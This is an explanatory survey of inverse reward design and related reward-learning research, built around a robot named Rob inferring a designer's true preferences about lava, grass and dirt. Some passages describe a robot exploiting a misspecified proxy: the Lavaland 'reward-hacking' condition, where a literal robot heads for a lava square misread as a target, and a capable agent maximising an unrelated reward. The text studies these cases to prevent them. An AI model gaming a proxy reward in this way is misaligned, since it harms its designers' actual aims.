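This constant comes from maximum-entropy IRL, a method for learning rewards from demonstrations. That method assumes that a person with true weights w follows trajectory ξ with probability exp(w·φ(ξ)) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ′)) dξ′. Suppose Rob sees β independent demonstrations whose feature counts average φ̃. Multiplying their probabilities together gives:

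exp(β w·φ̃) / (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This is the IRD likelihood with Z(w) in place of Z̃(w). To use the approximation, Rob plans in the training environment with Alice's proxy and records the resulting feature counts. He then runs IRL as if Alice had demonstrated this behaviour β times. The better he thinks she is at designing rewards, the larger β is. In the example β is 1, so he reasons as if he had watched Alice walk the dirt route once.

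The IRL approximation gives exactly the right answer in the example because each of the two routes results from exactly one proxy. It differs from the exact calculation when several proxies lead to the same route. Suppose Alice could also have written A as her proxy, which leads to the dirt route just as B does. The exact calculation now gives C a probability of 4.4%, because two of the three available proxies lead to the dirt route and a careless designer who didn't mind grass could easily have written one of them. The approximation counts routes, not proxies, so it still gives 2.4%. The exact answer therefore depends on which proxies Rob thinks Alice could have written, and he may be wrong about that.

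### What the normalising constant corrects for

Without a normalising constant, Rob would favour any candidate that gives high rewards to everything. Suppose he added a fourth candidate that gives every square a weight of +10. The dirt route would be worth 50 under this candidate and −5 under the others, so exp(β w·φ̃) would be far larger for the new one. But the grass route would also be worth 40 under it, and high rewards for both routes don't explain why Alice wrote B. Dividing by the normalising constant removes the reward the routes have in common, so the probability of Alice's choice depends only on the difference between them.

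Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory in the training environment doesn't change the posterior. The shift multiplies both exp(β w·φ̃) and every term of Z̃(w) by exp(β w·φ₀), so the factors cancel. It also doesn't change which trajectories the robot prefers. The same proof works for the IRL approximation.

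Suppose, for example, that both routes began with an extra grass square outside Alice's gate. Under A and B, each route would be worth 3 less, but the dirt route would still be better by 3, so Rob's posterior would be the same. This is also why we could leave out the reward for reaching the target.

The result doesn't extend to multiplying a candidate's weights, which, as in any noisy-rational choice, has the same effect as multiplying β.

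### The parallel with language

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD with pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" will usually conclude that not all of them are. The sentence would still be true if all of them were red, but a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so.

Recent models describe this kind of interpretation with two levels of Bayesian reasoning. They begin with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. The speaker chooses words that will convey her meaning to this literal listener. The real listener knows this and works backwards from her words to what she probably meant.

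In IRD, Alice is the speaker, her proxy is the sentence, and her true reward is what she means. The literal listener is a robot that maximises the proxy, and Rob is the real listener. Just as the speaker could have said "all", Alice could have written C. If she didn't mind grass, C would have served her better, so her choice of B suggests she does mind.

The same argument does not apply to lava, because what a designer leaves out of a reward is informative only if including it would have changed the robot's behaviour in training. Alice's training environment had no lava, so a penalty for it would have made no difference and she had no reason to write one. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

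The model also has a drawback. Suppose Alice thought carefully, decided to penalise lava, and wrote A. In training, A leads to the same route as B, so Rob would still consider A and B equally likely and would learn nothing from the penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly treat rewards that lead to similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

This makes sense when the weight on lava is an accident, as when Rob's perception system returns a meaningless classification. It makes less sense when the designer chose the weight on purpose, since people rarely write a penalty of −8 for something they don't mind. Alice could avoid the problem by telling Rob that she also wrote the reward for an environment with lava. The penalty would then affect his behaviour there, so he would have a reason to take it seriously.

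### How IRD differs from IRL

IRL starts from observed behaviour, while IRD starts from a written reward and assumes that it leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see the two as complementary ways for people to communicate what they want.

IRD still differs from IRL when it is approximated with pretended demonstrations, because the demonstrations come from Rob's own planning. Alice therefore doesn't have to be able to perform the task. She could write a reward for flying a helicopter without knowing how to fly one. Her slips and habits affect the evidence only through the mistakes she makes in writing the reward.

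On the other hand, Rob can learn about lava by watching Alice avoid it, but he can learn about it through IRD only if she wrote her reward for an environment that contains lava.

### How IRD differs from cooperative IRL

In both IRD and classic IRL, the person acts as if the robot were not trying to interpret her. Cooperative IRL drops this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) define it as a game between a human and a robot who share the same reward. This reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human knows. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action. They then see each other's actions and receive the reward, and the state changes in a way that can depend on both actions. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, without a separate reward for teaching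 or learning.

Games in which several players each have private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In cooperative IRL only θ is private, so the search for the best pair of strategies can be reduced to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot observe everything. The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

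Classic IRL is a special case. If the human acts like an expert who ignores the robot, and the robot must later act alone, the robot's best strategy during the demonstration is to run IRL. But if the human knows that the robot is running IRL, acting like an expert is generally not her best strategy. The paper's example is a grid with two areas of high reward. An expert goes to one and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is but little else. A human trying to teach visits both, giving up some reward during the demonstration so that the robot learns more.

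In IRD, Alice resembles the expert. She writes the proxy she thinks will work best in the training environment for a robot that takes it literally, and she has no reason to add anything just to inform Rob. If she knew Rob would interpret her reward, she might choose her training environment more carefully, for example by adding a patch of lava to show him how she feels about it. Under IRD, Rob could not recognise that she added the lava to teach him, but he could still learn from a proxy she wrote for that environment.

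Teaching helps only if the robot interprets it correctly. Hadfield-Menell finds that teaching can make learning substantially more efficient, but also studies a task in which the human chooses actions purely as signals to the robot. The pair can learn as well as possible with a shared code, but their performance can become arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the human encoded them. The same could happen with a written reward. If Alice writes a penalty for lava as a hint to Rob, and he uses IRD with a training environment that has no lava, he will ignore the hint.

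## Lavaland: acting cautiously when the intended reward is uncertain

Rob now has to drive in an environment that contains lava. He has concluded from Alice's proxy that she probably dislikes grass, but he still thinks she is as likely to dislike lava as not to mind it. Suppose the test environment offers a shortcut across two dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour across six dirt squares. Both routes reach the target, so we can again ignore the target's reward.

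| Candidate (dirt, grass, lava) | Posterior | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1, −3, −8) | 0.488 | −10 | −6 |
| B (−1, −3, 0) | 0.488 | −2 | −6 |
| C (−1, 0, 0) | 0.024 | −2 | −6 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally plans with B, so it takes the shortcut. Running IRD doesn't change this if Rob then picks the route with the highest expected reward:

Shortcut: (0.488 × −10) + (0.512 × −2) = −5.90

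Detour: −6

If Rob instead judges each route by its lowest value under any candidate reward, the shortcut is worth −10 and the detour −6, so he takes the detour.

### Why a posterior alone does not make Rob careful

With linear rewards, averaging a route's reward over the candidates gives the same result as scoring the route once with the average weights. Rob's average weights are −1 for dirt, −2.93 for grass and −3.90 for lava. He therefore acts exactly as if he were certain that a lava square has a reward of −3.90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward ignores the uncertainty that IRD was meant to uncover.

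Rob can still avoid the lava when he maximizes expected reward. If A gave lava a weight of −100, the shortcut would have an expected reward of about −51 and he would take the detour. But if he had no idea whether new terrain tends to be good or bad, and thought weights of −8 and +8 equally likely, the average would be 0 and he would drive over lava as readily as the literal robot.

One way to make Rob careful is to subtract a penalty for variance, which measures how much a route's reward differs between candidates. The shortcut has a variance of about 16 and the detour has none. Subtracting 1% of the variance lowers the shortcut's score to −6.06, which is enough to make him take the detour.

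Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning instead. The robot samples rewards from its posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. A larger sample makes the robot more cautious. If A had a probability of only 2.4%, a sample of ten rewards would miss it 78% of the time and Rob would usually take the shortcut, but a sample of 100 would miss it only 9% of the time.

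### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. They generated maps at random, favouring maps where neighbouring squares match. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In the side-effect condition, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. This is the situation in the three-candidate example.

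The reward-hacking condition gives the robot two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors agree everywhere on the training map. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as a target. If the proxy relies only on the second sensor and gives a target 10 points, a lava square three steps away looks better than a real target eight steps away. But a reward with the same weights on the first sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so IRD assigns it the same probability. Under that reward, the lava square is worth only as much as grass. The real target is worth 10 under either reward, so a worst-case planner goes there.

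These two conditions are unrealistic because they give the robot convenient features for whatever turns out to matter. In the other two, the robot observes 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, rather than the terrain type itself. The designer wants to give a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist.

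She can turn these values into a proxy in two ways. She can collect 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target and fit a linear reward to the raw numbers. Alternatively, she can train a classifier that labels each square as one of the three known terrains and attach the values to the labels.

Rob could be wary of lava even without a lava feature. Suppose one of the 50 numbers measures heat. Grass, dirt and targets are all cool, so the weight on heat barely affects what he does in training, and the posterior includes rewards that weight heat very differently. Lava is hot, so these rewards give it very different values. At least one will probably give it a very low value, so a worst-case planner will stay away.

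### Results

The researchers compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that each used one of the two approximations to IRD, measuring the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They describe the results in the text but give no percentages there.

With IRD, the robot avoided the lava in the side-effect condition and went less often to the deceptive squares in the reward-hacking condition. Results were broadly similar with raw observations, even though the robot had no feature for lava.

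All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It has to label every lava square as dirt, grass or target, so it has a good chance of labelling at least one as a target, which attracts the literal robot. IRD has trouble because the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, so the robot has to find a linear reward that reproduces behaviour based on the labels while also working out how uncertain that reward is. The classifier setup is closer to how the original accident happened, since Alice's perception system also had no category for lava.

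These experiments show that combining IRD with worst-case planning can avoid unforeseen terrain, but they don't show how much each part contributes, because the main comparison includes neither a robot that uses IRD and maximises expected reward nor a cautious robot without IRD. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. No person wrote any of the proxies, which the researchers picked at random in the first two conditions and set to the fixed values above in the others.

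### Worst case per step or per trajectory

A worst-case planner can look for the worst reward in two ways. It can pick one reward from the sample and apply it to the whole trajectory, or it can pick the worst reward separately at each step:

Per trajectory: choose the ξ with the highest value of min over i of w_i·φ(ξ)

Per step: choose the ξ with the highest sum, over its states s, of min over i of w_i·φ(s)

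The two methods agree in the three-candidate example because no candidate gives any terrain a lower weight than A does. They can differ when there are two kinds of unfamiliar terrain. Suppose Rob also encounters ice, and his sample contains one reward that gives lava −8 and ice 0, and another that gives lava 0 and ice −8. A route across two dirt squares, one lava square and one ice square totals −10 under either reward. The per-step method scores it −18 because it counts −8 for the lava and −8 for the ice, although no single reward in the sample gives both weights. If the alternative is a route of twelve dirt squares, Rob crosses the lava and ice under the per-trajectory method and goes around them under the per-step method.

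The per-step method is easier to compute because Rob can work out the lowest reward for each square in advance and then plan as usual. The per-trajectory method doesn't give each square a fixed reward, so the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the per-step and per-trajectory methods before their main experiment and found the per-step method substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot works from a limited sample of rewards. The per-step method needs one sampled reward in which lava is bad and another in which ice is bad, while the per-trajectory method needs a single reward in which both are bad. If each terrain independently had a 10% chance of being bad in a sampled reward, both would be bad in only one reward in a hundred. The per-step method's extra pessimism may therefore help mainly by compensating for gaps in the sample.

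### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same feature counts to every trajectory doesn't affect IRD's posterior, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses.

Suppose we measure both routes relative to the shortcut, by subtracting its two dirt squares and one lava square from each. The shortcut is now worth 0 under every candidate. The detour has four more dirt squares and one fewer lava square, so it is worth −4 + 8 = 4 under A and −4 under B and C. Its worst case, −4, is below 0, so the same worst-case planner now drives through the lava, even though the map and Alice's preferences haven't changed. Whichever route we use as zero looks safe because every candidate gives it a value of 0.

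The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should compare each trajectory with a meaningful reference, and they tried three such references.

The robot can set the features of its starting square to zero. Staying there is then worth 0 under every candidate reward function, so the robot tends to remain in place when it is very unsure about everything else.

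It can use the average feature counts from training, and it then tries to reproduce the mix of terrain that the proxy would have led to during training. In the running example, these counts are five dirt squares, worth −5 under all three candidates, so Rob still takes the detour.

Or it can compare the trajectory with all the others. For each sampled reward w_i, it subtracts

c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ

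This is a soft version of the highest reward available under w_i, so a trajectory scores well if it is close to the best option under every sampled reward. If the shortcut and the detour are the only trajectories, each has a worst case of about −4.02 and Rob has no preference between them. The shortcut earns 4 less than the detour if A is correct and 4 more if B or C is.

Training feature counts worked best in Lavaland. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like those it had planned in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. They also made this comparison with the same side-effect and reward-hacking features as in the main experiment, so the planner may have suited Lavaland unusually well.

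### The cost of caution

A worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose the shortcut crosses an unfamiliar shiny square instead of lava, and Rob thinks the square is equally likely to be worth +50 or −8. The shortcut has an expected reward of 19 but a worst case of −10, so he takes the detour at −6. He would take it even if he thought the chance of gold was 99%, as long as the bad reward was in his sample.

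Caution can also stop a robot from doing much. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares a variance penalty with worst-case planning, using two settings of each. The risk-averse planner chose more certain actions than an ordinary one. But in an illustrated example, both methods made the robot prefer to stay close to where it started, because the penalty for uncertainty was large compared with the reward it could gain. The two methods also chose different routes, so what a cautious robot does depends on which method it uses.

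A less conservative approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy for the same reward would have earned. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes this as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward that maximises the robot's regret. In the gold example, the shortcut has a regret of 4 if the square is bad, and the detour has a regret of 54 if the square is gold. Rob takes the shortcut because its largest possible regret is smaller.

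Regret also has a built-in reference point, since it compares the robot's reward with the best it could have earned. Adding the same feature counts to every trajectory changes both rewards by the same amount, so regret stays the same.

However, the policy with the smallest maximum regret is harder to compute, and finding it is intractable in general, according to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012). *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives an algorithm for tasks with uncertain costs and transition probabilities. The algorithm is exact when the uncertainties are independent, but when they are coupled, a better solution takes more computation. Rob's uncertainty is coupled, because one weight on lava applies to every lava square on the map.

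### Limits of the inference

Worst-case planning cannot protect Rob from a hazard that none of his candidates penalises. With only B and C on his list, he would still take the shortcut. A sample of linear rewards also cannot include a worst case that only a non-linear reward could express.

IRD requires planning during inference, which was feasible on small grids but is a bottleneck in larger environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using agent models that plan only approximately, or training a system that learns to plan quickly.

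Planning with many rewards also adds computation while the robot is running. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) avoids this by choosing a single cautious set of weights at the end of training. It starts from demonstrations rather than a proxy reward, and the robot avoids terrain whose reward is very uncertain, such as water that the demonstrations didn't cover. The designer then has to decide, before the robot reaches the new terrain, how cautious it should be.

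### Robustness without a prior

IRD needs a prior, which may be wrong. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, don't use one. They assume only that the true reward lies in a feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the evidence. The robot then chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. When the task is to plan in a new environment, the loss is regret.

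They do not list written rewards among their types of evidence, but Rob could treat the dirt route that Alice's proxy produces in training as a demonstration of optimal behaviour. This rules out C, under which the grass route would have been better, and leaves A and B. The shortcut has a regret of 4 under A, and the detour has a regret of 4 under B. Their framework lets the robot choose at random, so Rob does best by tossing a coin, which reduces his largest expected regret to 2 and means he drives through lava half the time.

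This theory therefore supports accounting for uncertainty, but not avoiding everything unfamiliar. How often Rob risks the lava depends on how bad it could be. If A gave lava a weight of −100, the shortcut would have a regret of 96 under A, and Rob's best random strategy would be to take it only 4% of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli call the largest loss still possible after the best choice the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If it is too high, they recommend gathering more evidence or accepting a weaker guarantee. This would be useful to Rob, because a worst-case planner picks the least bad route but doesn't check whether it is acceptable.

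Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, but does not plan. They illustrate it on a small simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object. The true preference was 0.39 in favour of the first policy. After six pieces of evidence, the rewards in the feasible set gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence did not settle which policy was better. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. These guarantees hold only if the feasible set contains the true reward, so this approach doesn't solve the problem of missing candidates either.

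### When a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a much more capable agent. The designer fixes a proxy reward over outcomes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the performance of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the performance of a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, and which might rearrange the world into something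 unrecognisable.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep performance above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It grows as the expected result of maximising an unrelated reward falls further below the threshold. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/p safe ones to make it likely that at least one is available.

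Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an unrelated reward is 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues consider a much larger case, in which a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them.

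The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. IRD instead relies on the assumption that a dirt square is worth the same in the test environment as in training.

An extension of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same reward. If we treat all lava-free routes in Lavaland as one group of roughly equal value, and nearly every map has such a route, then p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping would help their coding agent, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment. This isn't true of Lavaland, where a map may block one dirt route and leave another open.

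Where the assumptions do hold, the theorem would still apply to IRD. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with correct beliefs does at least as well on average by maximising the posterior mean of the true reward as by maximising the proxy. But the same minimum applies, because the posterior mean contains no more information than the proxy it came from. The minimum can also apply to worst-case planning, because the worst-case score of each trajectory is a fixed reward if Rob fixes his sample and reference point before he learns about the environment.

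Marklund and colleagues give more support to staying close to behaviour known to be harmless, which resembles using the initial state or the training feature counts as a reference point. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed policy if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to such policies. They show only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. Their proof uses a proxy equal to a scaled-down true reward plus random noise, whereas Alice's proxy is systematically wrong because she never thought of lava.

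Restricting an agent like this also limits how useful it can be, so they suggest letting it keep learning what the designer wants while it acts. Rob could then ask Alice about the lava instead of always driving round it.

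## Getting more evidence from the designer: separate rewards and comparisons

Alice wrote her reward for a map without lava, so Rob cannot tell whether she minds it and drives around it. With more evidence from her, he could be less cautious. She could write separate rewards for different maps, choose between rewards that Rob suggests, or write a reward for a map that he picks. Researchers have tried all three, keeping IRD's model of how designers choose rewards.

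### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually test a reward in several environments and look for one set of weights that works in all of them. This can take many rounds of tuning, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment may break it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a different proxy for each environment, and the robot infers a common reward from these proxies. The paper calls this independent reward design and the usual approach joint reward design.

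The robot treats each proxy as a separate piece of evidence about the true weights w:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Here w̃₁ is the proxy for environment M̃₁, and so on, and each factor after the prior is an ordinary IRD likelihood. Multiplying them requires the proxies to be conditionally independent given the true reward. That is, given what Alice wants, the proxy she writes for one map must depend only on that map, not on her proxies for other maps.

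Suppose Rob has four candidates for Alice's weights, which he initially thinks equally likely, and β is 1. On map 1, he can cross two dirt squares and two grass squares or follow five dirt squares. On map 2, he can cross two dirt squares and one lava square or follow six dirt squares. Alice writes (−1, −3, 0) for map 1, which has no lava, and (−1, 0, −8) for map 2, which has no grass. Each proxy makes Rob take the all-dirt route on its own map. If Alice could have written any of the four candidates as her proxy, Rob's beliefs change as follows:

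| Candidate (dirt, grass, lava) | Prior | After map 1 | After both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, −8) | 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.935 |
| (−1, −3, 0) | 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.017 |
| (−1, 0, −8) | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.001 |

Rob infers the weight on grass from map 1 and the weight on lava from map 2. He is now about 94% sure that Alice dislikes both, although neither of her proxies penalises both. His posterior averages are −2.86 for grass and −7.86 for lava. Averaging the two proxies would instead give −1.5 and −4, because it would treat the 0 for grass on map 2 as evidence that Alice is indifferent to grass.

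The independence assumption may fail in practice. If Alice starts each new reward from a copy of the last one, she may also copy its mistakes. On a map like map 1, her choice of proxy multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 20, so two such maps would multiply them by about 400 if the two choices were independent. But if she copied the second proxy without much thought, Rob has learnt little more than he did from the first.

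Ratner and colleagues wanted to make rewards easier to write rather than to make robots cautious, so their robot plans with the average weights. They note that it could use the same posterior for risk-averse planning.

### Studies with real people

Ratner and colleagues tested independent design on people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They needed to know the true reward to measure regret, so they chose one themselves, hid it, and showed participants the trajectory it produces. Participants used sliders to adjust the reward weights until the robot behaved the same way. Everyone tried both methods, tuning a separate reward for each environment and tuning a single reward for all of them.

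The first study had 30 participants and five grid worlds, each missing some terrain types. The researchers then measured regret on 100 randomly generated grids. The second study had 60 participants and a simulated Jaco robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set four weights, one each for the distance from the arm's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

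Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for speed and ease of use. In the grid world, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49. The differences were statistically significant in both studies, though the time saving in the grid world was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04).

Some of this advantage could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from writing separate rewards. To check, the researchers also applied IRD to the jointly designed reward. This reduced its regret in the grid world, as expected, but independent design still did significantly better in both the grid world and the arm study. Practice probably doesn't explain the advantage either, because participants in the grid world always used independent design first, so any practice would have helped joint design, and the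 arm study varied the order.

Participants could see the behaviour they were supposed to produce, which made the task easier than real reward design. Alice would have to decide for herself which route she wanted on each map. Ratner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and planned to study independent design in more realistic conditions.

### When separate rewards stop helping

Ratner and colleagues looked for the limits of the method in three further grid-world experiments, each with 80 participants. Over a wider range of conditions, the method still took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average, a smaller advantage than in the main studies.

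One experiment varied how many rewards would produce the desired route in each environment. When many rewards work, a designer can find one quickly, and participants spent less time on such environments. Independent design reduced regret significantly in these environments. When few rewards worked, each environment was hard even on its own, and the reduction was smaller and not significant.

But if an environment is so easy that nearly any weight on grass makes Rob take the right route, he learns little from Alice's success about how much she dislikes grass. Regret was lower overall when few rewards worked, because a designer who found one of them gave the robot more precise evidence. Independent design works best in environments that are easy enough to solve separately but different enough that the robot can narrow down the true reward by combining them.

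Another experiment varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each environment. Independent design did best with three or four. With all five, the designer has to set every weight for every environment, so dividing up the task saves little effort. With only two, the trade-offs are so simple that joint design is also easy.

The last experiment used three, five, seven or nine environments. Independent design led to lower regret and better ratings in every case, but saved a significant amount of time only with five environments. Each extra environment adds work because it needs another reward, and someone still has to choose which environments to use.

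### Asking about behaviour the designer would reject

Separate rewards still mostly reveal which behaviour Alice considers best in each environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) also ask her to compare behaviours she would never choose.

Their example is a flight-shopping assistant. Alice likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Later, the assistant books a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want. Ordinary IRD cannot prevent this, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best of the original options.

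In active IRD, Alice compares two rewards that ignore layovers. The assistant would pick a $6 overnight flight under one and an $8 daytime flight under the other. Both flights are worse than the $7 flight, but she prefers the $8 one, so the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

The same approach works for Rob. Suppose he knows that dirt is worth −1 to Alice and grass −3, but thinks lava equally likely to be worth −8 or 0. His training map now has some lava and three routes:

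| Route | Squares | Value if lava is −8 | Value if lava is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 grass | −6 | −6 |
| Lava | 8 dirt, 1 lava | −16 | −8 |
| Path | 12 dirt | −12 | −12 |

The lawn route is best whether or not Alice dislikes lava, so if she can choose among three proxies, one for each route, she will probably choose the one that leads across the lawn. At β = 1, that choice raises Rob's belief that she dislikes lava from 50% to only 53%.

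Rob can learn more by offering her (−1, −10, 0) and (−1, −10, −8). Both rewards exaggerate her dislike of grass, so he would avoid the lawn with either. The first gives lava a weight of 0, so he would take the lava route. The second gives it a weight of −8, so he would take the path. There is a 98% chance that she will choose the second if she minds lava, and the same chance that she will choose the first if she doesn't. Either answer will therefore leave Rob 98% sure of whether she minds lava.

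A perfectly reliable designer who picks the best of ten proxies can give at most ten different answers. If the designer instead compares the proxies two at a time, the comparisons can reveal a complete ranking, and ten proxies have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

### Scoring a question by information gain

Active IRD chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

Information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r) over the candidate rewards r

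H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An answer that Rob is certain of in advance has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. H(answer) is how uncertain Rob is about what Alice will say. H(answer | r) is how uncertain he would still be if he knew that r was her true reward, and that uncertainty comes entirely from her tendency to make mistakes.

In the example, Rob thinks Alice equally likely to choose either of the two rewards, so H(answer) is 1 bit. If he knew her view of lava, he could predict her choice with 98% confidence, which leaves 0.13 bits of uncertainty. The information gain is therefore 0.87 bits. Letting her choose freely among the three proxies would gain only 0.06 bits.

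Subtracting the uncertainty due to mistakes keeps Rob from asking pointless questions. Suppose he offers two rewards that lead to equally good routes. He cannot predict her answer, but only because she would choose at random whatever she thinks of lava. H(answer) and the average of H(answer | r) are both 1 bit, so the information gain is 0.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen without this correction. Their learner chooses where on a grid a simulated expert should begin a demonstration. One square is a jail that nobody can leave, so every action there has the same result and the expert acts at random. An earlier method, which chooses squares where the expert's actions are hard to predict, started every demonstration in the jail and learnt nothing. Choosing by information gain avoided this and did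 better than choosing at random.

### Building the list of options

Mindermann and colleagues describe two kinds of question. In a discrete query, the designer chooses from a short list of complete rewards. The robot first samples a pool of possible proxies and plans with each, so it doesn't have to plan again while the designer waits. With a pool of 100, there are about 75 million possible lists of five, too many to score, so the robot starts with a random proxy and repeatedly adds whichever one increases the information gain most. This takes only a few hundred evaluations.

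The smaller pool doesn't restrict what the robot can conclude, because the robot still updates its beliefs over the full set of candidate true rewards. A modest sample can also cover most of the behaviours worth asking about, since many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

Comparing complete rewards can be hard for the designer when the resulting behaviours differ in many ways. In a feature query, she sets only a few weights and the robot fixes the rest. Alice might move a slider for the lava weight and watch how Rob's route changes while he holds the grass weight at −10. The robot picks the adjustable features one at a time, again by information gain. It then searches for values of the fixed weights that would make her answer as informative as possible.

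### Results with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested active IRD only with simulated designers, who answered according to the same noisy-rational model that the robot used to interpret them. One task was to choose from 100 flights with 20 features each. The other was to navigate a 10×10 grid with 20 objects, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. The robot asked up to 20 questions about a single training environment, and the researchers measured its regret in 100 new ones.

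Ordinary IRD, which lets the designer choose from every available reward, did better than short lists after one question, but short lists did better after as few as five, even when the robot picked the options at random. By then, the robot had mostly found the best behaviour in training and needed comparisons between worse behaviours. For the same reason, choosing questions by information gain became more useful as the robot asked more of them. Building the lists one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists. Feature queries also did well, even with only one adjustable weight.

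In another experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features, while the questions still used only linear rewards. The robot could still infer the true reward because it learns from the behaviour each option produces, not from the option's weights. However, when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret.

The simulated designers behaved exactly as the robot's model assumes, so these results show which questions would be informative if real people did too. For example, the simulations assume that questions with longer lists are no harder to answer. Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers to future work.

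They also acknowledge that active IRD, like ordinary IRD, cannot learn about features absent from the training environment, and they suggest choosing the environment as well as the question.

### Letting the robot choose the environment

Designers normally revise a reward when they happen to find an environment where it fails, sometimes only after deployment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot looks for such environments during development. It proposes one, the designer writes a reward for it, and the robot updates its beliefs with IRD before proposing another.

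The robot again chooses maps by expected information gain. Suppose Rob knows that Alice dislikes grass but doesn't know how she feels about lava. He would learn nothing about lava from another map of grass and dirt, so its expected gain is 0. Map 2 from the earlier example, where a shortcut crosses one lava square, would have an expected gain of about 0.87 bits if each route came from one available proxy. A robot that planned with Alice's original reward would drive through the lava on that map. Choosing maps for information therefore also tends to expose failures, because informative maps and failures both occur where the rewards that still seem possible lead to different behavior.

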